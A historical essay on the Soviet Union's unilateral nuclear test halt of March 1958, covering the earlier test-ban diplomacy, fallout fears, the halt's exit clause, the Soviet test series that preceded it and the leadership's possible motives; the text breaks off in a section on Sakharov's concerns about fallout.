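# The Soviet unilateral nuclear test halt of March 1958 and the contest for world opinion

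## What was the argument over nuclear testing by early 1958?

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Clemens and Griffiths noted in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965) that this was the first unilateral test suspension by any country. A unilateral halt is one that a country announces and begins on its own, without an agreement with its rivals. A moratorium is any temporary halt without a binding treaty, whether by one country or several. By then governments had argued about testing for four years. The Soviet Union wanted the tests stopped without waiting for anything else, while the Western powers would stop only as part of a larger bargain.

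Only three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States had exploded its first in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952. France was working on a bomb but had not yet tested one, so the French government had its own reason to dislike a ban.

### What tests were for, and what they left behind

All three powers tested in series, which were planned groups of explosions over some weeks or months, followed by a gap in which the designers studied their measurements and drew up new devices. A government that had just finished a series therefore gave up little by not testing for the next few months. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958.

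*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations that draws on interviews with many of the participants, gives a fairly clear picture of what the American laboratories still hoped to learn. The laboratories wanted more explosive power for each pound of warhead, which mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union because Soviet missiles had greater thrust and could carry heavier loads. They also wanted a "clean" bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses both fission, the splitting of atoms, and fusion, the joining of atoms. Only fission leaves radioactive products behind, so the designers of a clean bomb try to draw as much of its energy as they can from fusion.

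Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on the ground. Few people outside the laboratories worried about it until 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout spread over some 7,000 square miles, endangered some of the islanders and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died, and Burr and Montford hold that radiation certainly played a part in his death. Soviet tests spread fallout too, and soon afterwards radioactive rain from one of their hydrogen bomb tests fell on Japan.

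Nobody knew how much harm small doses of radiation did, and Jacobson and Stein think the uncertainty probably made the alarm worse. The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that built and tested the weapons, published a reassuring report in February 1955, but many readers discounted it because the agency had an interest in the answer. The United Nations set up a scientific committee that December, but it published nothing until June 1958. In 2001, an American government study tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Scientists still dispute the effect of low doses, so the figure is uncertain, but the public of the 1950s had some reason to be afraid.

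Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister of India, was the first head of government to ask for a halt to nuclear testing. He was the best-known voice of the non-aligned countries, which had joined neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. He proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing on 2 April 1954, according to a White House chronology in the Marshall Islands archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation.

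President Dwight Eisenhower was tempted to accept a moratorium on testing. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council that May, and he thought that accepting one might put the Russians in a difficult position. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also saw that it would help the country's image. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, firmly opposed it. He and senior Pentagon officials believed that the United States needed tests to keep its lead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to go against the commission.

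In October 1954 a British diplomat suggested, on behalf of Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, that the West could offer Moscow a moratorium "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage", in the words of another American chronology that ICAAD holds. Dulles rejected the idea, then talked the French prime minister out of proposing a moratorium at the United Nations. Western officials had therefore considered using a test halt as propaganda more than three years before they accused Moscow of doing so.

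### The Soviet and Western proposals, 1955–57

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union became the first great power to propose a nuclear test ban. The ban was to be an early step in a large disarmament plan, and an international commission was to supervise it. By July 1956 the Soviet foreign minister was saying in a speech that the question of tests could be "settled independently" of disarmament, and Soviet diplomats had also decided that a ban needed no inspection. Soviet testing continued, and the chronology at ICAAD records four Soviet explosions in the eight weeks after the speech.

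The argument changed on 14 June 1957, when Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate at the United Nations' five-nation disarmament subcommittee in London, proposed that the powers suspend tests for two or three years. An international commission would supervise the suspension, with control posts on Soviet, American and British territory and in the Pacific. Moscow had dropped its old demands that a halt be permanent and that nobody inspect it. But Zorin wanted the West to agree to the halt in principle before the details of inspection were worked out.

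The Western powers had at first tied a test ban to wider disarmament. Eisenhower said in February 1955 that he saw nothing to gain from a separate ban outside "a decent and proper disarmament". In London his delegate, Harold Stassen, softened this position somewhat, but he kept the Western demand for a cut-off, an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, as a condition throughout. Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, which he gave to Zorin before the Soviet offer, said that the United States could consider a ten-month halt from the day a treaty took effect. The cut-off was to follow in the spring of 1959, under inspection, and he called the two "inseparable".

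The West kept this link after Zorin's offer in June. In a joint statement, recorded in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1957), the four Western delegations welcomed the control posts and said that a temporary suspension was now "within the realm of possibility", but only as part of a first-stage treaty that also reduced armed forces and stopped production for weapons. On 21 August, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957) offered a longer suspension, of up to two years, if Moscow agreed that a permanent halt to production for weapons would begin within that time. Until such a treaty came into force, the United States would continue testing as its security required. Eight days later, the West presented all its first-stage measures as a single package, to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

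By the end of August the two sides were close on how long a halt might last, and both accepted control posts. They still disagreed about the cut-off, and each had a reason for its position that the other could not easily address.

The Western objection to a test halt on its own was military. NATO counted on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and a halt would slow the improvement of those weapons while leaving the armies as they were. Several American officials also suspected that Moscow saw a halt as a way to move towards a ban on any use of nuclear weapons. They had some grounds for this, since Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly in September 1957 that stopping tests would be "a first practical step" towards complete prohibition. The weapons laboratories had also lobbied effectively against a halt. In June 1957 three scientists, including Edward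 Teller, described to Eisenhower a clean battlefield weapon that would kill with a burst of neutrons. Jacobson and Stein find Eisenhower more cautious about a halt at his press conference the day after the visit than at the one the week before.

The Soviets objected to the inspectors. Checking a test halt requires control posts with instruments that can detect distant explosions, but checking a cut-off requires inspectors to enter the plants that make uranium and plutonium and account for what they produce. Stassen thought a "comparatively simple" system would be enough, but Moscow rejected it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, gave a candid reason in his memoirs, when he recalled a later round of the talks: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A cut-off would also have frozen the stockpiles while the American one was the largest, which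 probably made it less attractive to Moscow.

I would not call either position absurd, but they were not equally easy to defend in public.

The Soviet offer addressed people's fear of fallout and was simple enough to explain in a sentence. Under the Western offer, people would have to accept more fallout until the powers had agreed on how to inspect plutonium plants. Jacobson and Stein find it curious that the American administration adopted the argument for linking a test halt to such inspection but did not explain it clearly to the public until later.

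In the General Assembly that autumn, India proposed that the powers suspend tests at once and leave a commission of experts to recommend the controls. The Assembly rejected this by 34 votes to 24, with 20 abstentions. Pakistan and Tunisia were the only African and Asian members to side with the West. The Assembly then endorsed the Western package by 56 votes to 9. Moscow responded by leaving the United Nations Disarmament Commission, on which Western allies held most of the seats, and the West no longer had a forum for negotiations.

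### The campaign against testing

Opposition outside governments peaked in 1957. In April, stations in fifty countries broadcast an appeal by Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel laureate, and the Pope endorsed it within days. Eighteen leading West German nuclear physicists declared they would not help build or test nuclear weapons. The Japanese government sent an envoy to all three nuclear capitals to ask them to stop testing. In the United States, Adlai Stevenson had suggested a halt during his unsuccessful 1956 presidential campaign, and the Soviet premier's public support for the idea probably did not help him. In May and June 1957, over two thousand American scientists signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling. Opponents' motives ranged from pacifism to anger that the only victims of nuclear war so far were not white, but Jacobson and Stein consider fallout the main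 reason the issue reached so many people.

### Sputnik, the petition and the call for a summit

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Three days later it announced a successful test of a new hydrogen warhead, and Soviet leaders pointed out that their missiles could easily carry such warheads. American officials who feared that the country was falling behind in missiles now had another reason to want lighter and better warheads, and so more tests. But Sputnik also changed who advised the president. In November Eisenhower made James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his special assistant for science, and on 1 December he moved a committee of scientists under Killian into the White House. Until then, most of the scientists who advised him on testing had worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or the Pentagon. Some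 of the newcomers disagreed with them, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who argued in 1958 that the United States was ahead in warheads and that further testing by both sides would only shrink its lead.

Pauling's petition for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests had meanwhile spread abroad. On 13 January 1958 he handed it to the Secretary General of the United Nations with the signatures of more than nine thousand scientists from forty-three countries (Khrushchev gave the number as 9,235). The signatures made it harder for Strauss and his agency to present worry about fallout as a layman's mistake.

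Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, faced a Labour opposition that wanted hydrogen bomb tests to end, but Britain's young weapons programme still needed them. He hoped for American help with the programme. In October 1957 Eisenhower had promised him that he would ask Congress to change the law so that the two countries could share more nuclear knowledge, but Congress did not pass the change until the summer of 1958.

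With the Disarmament Commission inactive, Moscow turned to letters. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed on 10 December that the three powers stop testing on 1 January 1958 (*Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1957). Khrushchev replaced him as premier in March. Moscow sent similar letters to every member of the United Nations, and on 8 January Bulganin wrote again, calling for a summit meeting. A summit suited Moscow because the heads of government could discuss a test halt there without the rest of the Western package. These offers still depended on the other two powers. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate had told the General Assembly that his country would suspend its tests once the United States and Britain agreed to do the same.

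No country stopped testing on 1 January. Jacobson and Stein report that officials in Washington treated the correspondence mainly as an exercise in communications. They judged a reply by its likely effect on public opinion, and made no plans for what the United States would do if Moscow accepted some of the American proposals.

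## What did Moscow announce on 31 March 1958, and what did it leave itself free to do?

The test halt was the last main item of business at a session of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Its two chambers met jointly in the Great Kremlin Palace that afternoon, with foreign diplomats and reporters watching. The deputies passed a law on collective farms and tractor stations. They then approved Khrushchev's new government, in which Bulganin, who had signed the winter's letters about a test halt, became head of the State Bank. Gromyko then proposed that the Soviet Union stop nuclear tests unilaterally. Zaria Vostoka (1958), the Communist Party's Russian-language newspaper in Georgia, printed his speech and the resolution the next morning.

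Several speakers who followed Gromyko addressed an audience abroad. A lathe operator from a Leningrad factory was sure that workers in America, Britain and France would press their parliaments to do the same. The chairwoman of a Ukrainian collective farm expected women everywhere to support the halt and reminded German women of what the last war had cost. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb programme, appealed to the world's scientists to work together on peaceful fusion power. The deputies then unanimously adopted the resolution, along with appeals to the American Congress, the British Parliament and the parliaments of all other countries.

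In their appeals, the deputies asked for little more than support. *Appeal by Russia* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, gives extracts from the one to Parliament. The deputies noted "with deep regret" that Britain and the United States had not agreed to stop testing by 1 January, added that every explosion increased the radioactive deposits on the earth's surface, and urged Parliament to back the Soviet initiative. Eisenhower and Macmillan decided when their countries tested, so appeals to their legislatures could work only through political pressure at home.

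Gromyko and the deputies also used the sitting to oppose nuclear arms for West Germany. On 25 March the Bundestag, the West German parliament, had voted to allow nuclear weapons and missiles for the country's forces. Gromyko devoted a large part of his speech to this, and the deputies sent the Bundestag a separate appeal. They also told the chairmen of their two chambers to write to the parliaments of the wartime allies and of the countries that Hitler had attacked. Some West Germans were protesting too. Rosner, in *German workers buck atom weapon plan*, reported that several thousand workers at an engineering plant in Kassel had stopped work over the plan.

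### The promise, the appeal and the exit clause

In the first point of the resolution, the Soviet Union promised to stop testing "all kinds of atomic and hydrogen weapons". The promise covered bombs of every size and tests both underground and in the air, but not weapons production, existing stockpiles or missile tests. Gromyko told the deputies that ending tests would not remove the danger of nuclear war, and that a complete ban on the weapons was still the main Soviet aim.

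In the second point, the Supreme Soviet instructed the government to ask the other nuclear powers to take similar steps, so that testing would end "everywhere and for all time". That phrase refers to the general halt Moscow was asking for, not to how long the Soviet Union would refrain from testing on its own.

The exit clause follows directly. If the other nuclear powers continued to test, the Soviet government would "naturally be free to act", in the English version that Time magazine printed, with Soviet security in mind. The wording left Moscow a great deal of room:

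- The freedom belonged to the government, so Khrushchev could resume testing without asking the Supreme Soviet again.
- There was no notice period, and no rule about how many Western tests it would take.
- The government would be free to resume, but had not said that it would.
- France had no bomb yet and so could not "continue" testing, and it is unclear whether a first French explosion would have counted.

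In his speech, Gromyko justified the exit clause by arguing that if one side held a series of tests, the other would hurry to do the same so as not to fall behind. He also complained that the Western powers had not responded in kind when the Soviet Union cut its forces by 1,840,000 men between 1955 and 1957. He warned that the Soviet Union would not go on disarming alone while the West built up its forces, because disarmament had to rest on "honest agreement". The clause let him propose a unilateral test halt while ruling out unilateral disarmament.

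How much the clause mattered depended on what the other two powers were about to do. Both had tests coming.

| Power | Last main tests before 31 March 1958 | Next tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Series of January to March, last explosion on 22 March | None announced |
| United States | Nevada series, ended in October 1957 | Hardtack, in the Pacific, from 28 April |
| Britain | Hydrogen bomb test off Christmas Island, November 1957 | Hydrogen bomb test off Christmas Island, 28 April |

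Hardtack, the large American test series of 1958, was already public knowledge. *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter dated the day of the announcement, reported that the United States planned a series in April. On 26 March, Eisenhower had said that foreign scientists and reporters could watch one of that summer's explosions, which was meant to show progress in reducing fallout. Unless Washington cancelled a series it had been preparing for months, the condition in the exit clause would be met within about four weeks.

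The Soviet Union promised to stop testing for as long as its two rivals did, when both were about to start tests. I think this is the most important fact about the announcement.

The March announcement still differed from Bulganin's December proposal, under which the Soviet Union would have stopped testing only if the other nuclear powers did. Now it stopped first and kept the right to resume if they did not follow. In the meantime it could describe itself as the only nuclear power that had given up testing, and any American test would take place while the Soviet test sites were quiet.

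In his reply of 8 April, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the promise came in "bold headlines" and the exit clause in "small type". That was a little unfair, since the Soviet leaders had not hidden the clause. Gromyko repeated it in his speech, and the Federation of American Scientists reported it the same day.

### Khrushchev's letters of 4 April

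Khrushchev followed the resolution with letters to Eisenhower and Macmillan. The Soviet ambassador delivered the letter to Eisenhower through Dulles on 4 April. The N.Z. Press Association's *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958) includes extracts released by Tass, the Soviet news agency. The British government said only that it was studying the letter to Macmillan. In a similar letter to the Chinese premier, *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), Khrushchev explained that he had asked both Western governments to join the halt.

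Khrushchev's letter to Eisenhower mostly repeated the deputies' resolution, but it added that the halt ran from 31 March. The resolution had given no starting date, and the Federation of American Scientists had noticed the omission.

He also restated the exit clause in more reluctant terms. If the other powers preferred to go on testing, the Soviet Union would have "no other choice" but to consider itself free of its commitment, and his government "would not like this to happen". The legal effect was the same, but with the new wording he blamed Washington and London in advance for any later Soviet test.

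In a passage aimed at Eisenhower in particular, Khrushchev said it would be right for the Soviet Union and the United States, which had developed the weapons first and held large stocks, to take the lead together in ending tests. He did not mention Britain in that sentence, though it was about to test a hydrogen bomb.

### Duration and inspection

Moscow set no end date for the halt, having dropped the two- or three-year limit in its June 1957 offer. The halt could in principle last indefinitely, or only until the first Western explosion, which came on 28 April.

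The resolution also does not mention inspection. Gromyko discussed it in his speech, but he treated the question as already settled in Moscow's favor. He claimed that modern instruments could easily detect any nuclear explosion, and that Moscow had offered control posts in 1957 only so that opponents of a ban would have no excuse. He said the West's continued refusal to stop testing showed that inspection had never been the real obstacle.

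He had some fresh evidence for the first claim from the United States. On 6 March the Atomic Energy Commission had published a report on a small underground explosion in Nevada the previous September. According to the report, instruments had picked up the shock no more than about 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone remembered newspaper reports of much more distant readings and asked a government survey for its list of stations. On 10 March the commission issued a correction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a station in Alaska, 2,320 miles away, had recorded the explosion. Gromyko told the deputies that the commission had concealed data proving that inspection was entirely possible.

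The correction did not prove as much as he wanted. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, called the error inadvertent and pointed out that recording a tremor is easier than knowing what caused it. Libby wrote that it was not yet clear that a distant station with no warning of the test could have identified it as a nuclear explosion. This objection was serious because a country that wanted to cheat would not announce its tests beforehand.

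Khrushchev's own statements suggested more willingness to accept international control than the resolution did. His letter to Eisenhower refers to "the establishment of the necessary international control for the discontinuance of tests", and Eisenhower took up the phrase in his reply. The phrase probably refers to the 1957 proposal, because the matching passage in Khrushchev's letter to Zhou describes offers from earlier years. But according to *U.S. Says Russia Is Distorting Issues*, a news report of 4 April, Khrushchev also said during a visit to Budapest that week that the Soviet Union would accept international supervision of a test suspension.

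None of this put inspectors or control posts in place. The Western powers had to rely on their own instruments and Soviet assurances to know whether Moscow was observing the halt it had already begun.

### The Soviet tests of January to March 1958

Later lists of Soviet tests contain fifteen entries for the first three months of 1958.

| Date | Site | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Semipalatinsk | 1.3 |
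| 17 January | Semipalatinsk | 0.5 |
| 23 February | Novaya Zemlya | 860 |
| 27 February | Novaya Zemlya | 250 and 1,500 |
| 13 March | Semipalatinsk | 1.2, and one under 0.001 |
| 14 March | Semipalatinsk | 35 |
| 14 March | Novaya Zemlya | 40 |
| 15 March | Semipalatinsk | 14, and one with no yield |
| 18 March | Semipalatinsk | 0.16 |
| 20 March | Semipalatinsk | 12 |
| 21 March | Novaya Zemlya | 650 |
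| 22 March | Semipalatinsk | 18 |

Two of the fifteen produced little or no explosion. The thirteen that clearly worked released about 3.4 megatons in total, nearly all of it from the four largest. These four took place over Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands. At least three of the large devices were warheads for new missiles: two for the R-12, a land-based medium-range missile, and one for the R-13, a submarine missile.

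Eisenhower called the series one "of unprecedented intensity", and the test lists support this description. The Soviet Union carried out nine tests in 1956 and sixteen in 1957. In 1958 it carried out ten in the ten days from 13 to 22 March, counting the two failures. Moscow announced the halt nine days after the last of these tests.

Much less of this was public at the time. The Soviet government did not announce its tests in advance, and Eisenhower wrote that it had conducted the series as secretly as it could. American newspaper readers knew that a large series had just ended but knew few of the details. Time placed the tests in Siberia, but the test sites were Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic Ocean. The exact dates, yields and warhead types became public only much later, and the Russian government's own catalogue dates from 1996.

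American intelligence knew more than the newspapers reported. It gave the Soviet explosions it detected "Joe" numbers, after Stalin, and twelve of the fifteen entries have one, all except the three weakest. This gives some support to Gromyko's claim that outsiders could detect tests, at least in the open air, although all twelve were at known test sites and none was underground.

### What the halt cost the Soviet Union

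A little over six months passed between the explosion of 22 March and the next Soviet test, on 30 September. Comparing this pause with earlier ones is one way to judge what the Soviet Union gave up by halting its tests.

The Soviet Union had tested no nuclear weapons in 1950 or 1952, when its programme was young. About nine months passed between its 1954 and 1955 test series. Later gaps were shorter, at about five months between the spring and late summer of 1956 and about four months in the same part of 1957. A six-month pause was therefore well within the normal range, though perhaps one or two months longer than the recent gaps.

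I estimate that Moscow lost a month or two of testing to the halt, and possibly none. This is rough because it assumes that the designers would otherwise have kept to their earlier rhythm. They were testing more often each year, so they might have wanted to start again sooner. But such a large series also left them with more measurements to study than usual, which would have kept them busy for longer.

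The designers had probably not finished work on the warheads for the R-12 and the R-13 in March, since the Soviet Union exploded warheads for both again when it resumed testing that autumn. Kurchatov nonetheless told the deputies that the Soviet forces now had "all kinds of atomic and hydrogen weapons", according to the extracts from his speech in the *Pacific Tribune*, the Canadian Communist weekly that also carried Rosner's report.

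The Soviet Union would have given up much more if the West had accepted. A general halt would have stopped the work on those warheads, along with everything else that the Soviet Union tested that autumn. The United States would also have lost the whole of Hardtack, and Britain the hydrogen bomb tests that it still needed. The exit clause committed Moscow to this larger sacrifice only if Washington and London also stopped testing.

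## Why did the Soviet leadership stop testing then?

The Soviet Union gave up little by pausing briefly after a long series of tests, but its weapons designers could have paused without telling anyone. Khrushchev and his colleagues chose to announce the halt, and there is some evidence for each of five explanations. They may have wanted to win over foreign opinion before a summit, to take advantage of a gap in testing that was coming anyway, or to keep the bomb from West Germany and other countries. Soviet scientists who feared fallout may have persuaded them to stop. Finally, the halt may have been part of Khrushchev's plan to spend less on arms.

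More than one of these explanations can be true. Moscow had been asking for a test ban since May 1955, so a motive that held throughout those three years can explain why Khrushchev wanted testing to end, but not why he stopped in March 1958. The finished test series and the push for a summit best explain the timing. The other three motives were probably real to some degree, but Khrushchev also did things that are hard to reconcile with each of them.

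### How good the evidence is

The best evidence of motive would be a record of the Presidium, the small group of party leaders who made the main decisions, discussing whether to stop testing. The evidence below includes no such record, so any claim about motive is an inference.

*The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) comes closest to answering this question, but its account of that spring does not discuss the test halt. It uses Soviet party archives to follow relations between Moscow and Beijing, and describes several decisions the leaders took in those months, from a cut in the navy to aid for Chinese industry.

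Khrushchev's letters to other governments are the next best evidence. They show which reasons he was willing to give, and to whom, but not whether those were his real reasons. Memoirs are weaker evidence. The most relevant is by Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but he wrote it many years later and had no seat in the Presidium. American diplomats and intelligence analysts wrote at the time, but they had to infer Soviet motives from outside and tended to suspect propaganda.

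### The end of the test series

In the weeks before the announcement, the National Security Council had a panel of scientists and officials under Hans Bethe study what the Soviet Union would lose from a halt. The CIA supplied the estimate of Soviet losses. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) lists the CIA's paper, which dealt with a halt beginning in September 1958, among the panel's appendices. The published edition omits all sixteen pages as still secret, so the estimate can be read only through the panel's own report.

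The panel expected that by the end of 1958 Soviet warheads would probably meet most of the country's major military needs. But it assumed that Soviet designers would keep improving their warheads at the earlier rate, which would require more testing. If they stopped too soon, they would have no proven light warheads and no 20-megaton warhead. The panel would not credit the Soviet Union with a powerful 1,000-pound warhead, for example, unless Soviet designers had tested one.

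They would also have less chance to master boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb release more energy. Boosting allowed smaller and cheaper warheads.

The panel based its view of existing Soviet warheads on explosions before 1 January 1958, so it left out the big winter series. That series presumably filled some of the gaps, but it cannot have filled them all, since its largest explosion was 1.5 megatons.

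The remaining gaps mattered less to the Soviet Union than they would have to the United States. Soviet missiles carried heavier loads and did not need to fly as far. According to the panel, the Americans wanted a medium-range missile with a 1,500-mile range, while the Soviet equivalent apparently needed only about 1,000. Small battlefield weapons were also perhaps worth more to the United States.

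All this suggests that the Soviet Union could pause testing in the spring of 1958 with little harm to its weapons program, but that a permanent end would do more harm. The panel thought that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class at the end of the year, and that Soviet designers would then improve faster because they had further to go. If both sides tested indefinitely, both would end up close to the practical limit. Because the Soviet Union was behind and catching up, it had a technical reason to keep testing, so the state of its warheads does not explain why Khrushchev asked for a permanent ban.

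American officials disagreed about how much to rely on such comparisons. The Defense Department accepted the CIA's paper as a reasonable estimate, according to a memorandum in the ICAAD archive. But in comments also held there, Pentagon officials called it "untenable" to assume that testing mattered more to the Soviets than to the United States. They argued that the quality of each side's warheads was a poor measure of its overall military strength.

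The U.S. Department of State's later *Special National Intelligence Estimate* supports the Bethe panel's view of Soviet needs. Its analysts judged that Moscow had weapons with yields from under three kilotons to eight megatons, enough for ground troops, ships, aircraft and missiles. They were certain that the tests completed in 1958 were improving the stockpile, though these may include that autumn's tests as well as the winter's.

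The panel also cited a 1957 American estimate that if the Soviet leaders badly needed to test during a moratorium and ran a fair risk of being caught, they would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West. The exit clause suited that course because it let Khrushchev resume testing without cheating.

The technical explanation therefore accounts for the date of the halt and for how little the Soviet Union gave up by stopping. It cannot explain the ceremony in the Great Kremlin Palace, because earlier gaps between Soviet test series had needed no announcement.

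### The push for a summit

Moscow had been pressing for a summit of heads of government since the winter, but by March talks about it had stalled over the agenda. The U.S. Department of State's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*, a collection of diplomatic papers, records that on 28 February the Soviet government agreed that foreign ministers should meet first to prepare the summit. The next day it told France that the powers must settle the summit's date and place before the ministers met, which would have left the ministers little to do.

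On 3 March the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, called on Eisenhower and Dulles at the White House. He told them his government would not oppose holding the summit in an American city, and that he thought agreement was already in sight on some subjects. Dulles said he could not see which ones, since the Soviets would discuss an end to testing only if it were "divorced" from the cut-off. Eisenhower did not want the summit to be a "mere spectacle or a propaganda exercise".

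Four weeks later Moscow found a way round Dulles's objection. It could not make the West discuss testing separately from the cut-off, but it could stop its own tests without one and leave Western governments to explain why they would not do the same. If a summit then met in the spring or summer, Eisenhower would attend while the United States was carrying out its Hardtack tests.

This is an inference from the sequence of events, and no Soviet official makes the argument in these papers. But it fits how Moscow handled the announcement. Moscow appealed to foreign parliaments, wrote to governments that had no nuclear weapons and gave no details on inspection. These choices make more sense if the main audience was foreign opinion than if Moscow was preparing for a technical agreement.

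American diplomats had interpreted Soviet moves this way since January, when the Soviet Union announced a cut in its armed forces. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, took the cut as a further sign that the Soviet leaders did not expect serious disarmament talks soon. His colleagues in Washington agreed, pointing out that the Soviet Union had left the existing disarmament commission and asked for one with 82 members, which they thought "more suitable for propaganda than negotiation".

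Thompson and his colleagues knew the Soviet government well, but their judgement also suited Western governments that did not want to discuss a separate test halt. If Khrushchev had wanted only to win over world opinion, he could have kept making offers instead of declaring a halt, which put his own programme at some risk if the West accepted. But he had reason to think that offers no longer worked, since the one in December had changed nothing, and an actual halt was harder to dismiss than another letter.

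### Khrushchev's letter to Zhou Enlai

On 4 April Khrushchev explained the decision in a letter to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier. The letter reveals only a little more of his real thinking than his letters to Eisenhower and Macmillan, even though he was writing to an ally who needed no persuading that the West was at fault. The published English text comes from a Chinese copy in the Chinese foreign ministry archive, so the order and content of the arguments deserve more weight than single words.

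Khrushchev first argued that "hundreds of millions of people", from politicians and scholars to village workers and mothers, wanted the tests to end, and that the tests were speeding up the arms race. He then turned to health, citing the scientists' petition that Pauling had delivered in January. Every explosion, he wrote, added to the radioactive dust and threatened "the normal development of future generations". For these reasons, he said the question of ending the tests could not wait any longer.

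The next argument had less to do with public feeling. Only three countries had nuclear weapons, which made an agreement "relatively easy". Others might acquire them in time, and then "it will naturally become more complicated to reach an agreement".

Khrushchev did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Each new nuclear power is another government that has to consent, with its own conditions. A newcomer has also carried out few tests, so it loses more by stopping than a country that has carried out dozens. France was already in this position. By this argument, delay makes a ban harder to reach, and a power that wants one should accept a simple ban early instead of waiting for a better one. Apart from the harm to health, this is the only reason in the letter that explains why he might have been in a hurry.

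Khrushchev's argument concerned the difficulty of reaching an agreement, and he did not write that the spread of the bomb was dangerous in itself. He asked the Chinese government only to support the Soviet initiative, not to give up having a bomb. But he also told Zhou that he wanted a "permanent and universal" halt, which would have prevented China from testing a bomb of its own.

Khrushchev is unlikely to have stopped testing mainly to keep the number of nuclear powers at three, because he was helping China to build a nuclear bomb at the time. Pantsov and Pivovarov date his decision to the spring of 1957, when he agreed to provide the technology, help set up a nuclear centre near Beijing and have Soviet scientists train Chinese specialists. The first scientists arrived that May. The two governments signed a protocol on the work in October, and in January 1958 the Soviet Union gave China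 two missiles that could carry ten-kiloton warheads.

Some evidence suggests that he had limits in mind. On 30 June 1958 the Presidium approved instructions for talks with a Chinese military delegation, which allowed Soviet officers to show the visitors encryption machines and medicines for radiation sickness but no working models of atomic weapons. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) told the American secretary of state in September 1963 that the Soviet leadership was "clearly against" a Chinese bomb. By then the Soviet and Chinese governments were quarrelling in public about that year's test ban treaty, and it would be a mistake to assume the same hostility in April 1958.

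Pantsov and Pivovarov report that on 26 May Khrushchev spent an hour and a half with a Chinese delegation under Chen Yun, a deputy chairman of the Chinese party. Among other subjects, they discussed negotiations with Britain and the United States on the "nonproliferation of nuclear weapons". The phrase may be the historians' own, since Moscow was then discussing testing with the two Western powers. If Khrushchev did put it that way, it is some of the better evidence that he connected testing with nonproliferation.

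On 21 July, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, that a military conflict with the West was inevitable, but he acknowledged the "wisdom" of wider Soviet efforts to reduce international tension. He then complained jokingly that China had no atomic bomb. Mao was apparently willing to let Moscow campaign for peace, but he still wanted a bomb, which a universal test ban would have made much harder to get.

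### West Germany

The letter to Zhou does not mention West Germany, which took up much of Gromyko's speech on 31 March. Khrushchev may have thought the subject would interest a Chinese reader less than a European one. But the omission suggests that he raised Germany where he thought it would help the campaign, and that it was not essential to his case for the halt.

The timing also weakens this explanation. The Bundestag voted for nuclear arms only six days before the announcement, and Moscow had been asking for a test halt long before that. The vote probably served more as material for Gromyko's speech than as Khrushchev's reason to stop testing.

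If Soviet leaders saw the test halt as a step against West German nuclear arms, it was a weak one. A halt would have made it difficult for West Germany to develop a bomb, but it would not have prevented the United States from supplying finished weapons. Moscow was already backing a plan that addressed both problems. In October 1957, Adam Rapacki, the Polish foreign minister, had proposed that Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states should neither make nor host nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear powers should promise not to use them there. Bulganin supported the plan in his letters that winter.

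### Sakharov, Kurchatov and the fear of fallout

Some of the people who built the Soviet bombs were seriously worried about fallout. Sakharov first had to deal with it in 1953, while preparing to test an early hydrogen bomb. In November 1955 he watched the 1.6-megaton test of a more advanced design, which killed a soldier in a collapsed dugout and a small girl in a house 55 kilometres away. At the banquet that evening he proposed a toast that the bombs should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with a coarse joke. Sakharov understood him to mean that scientists made the weapons and others would decide how to use them.

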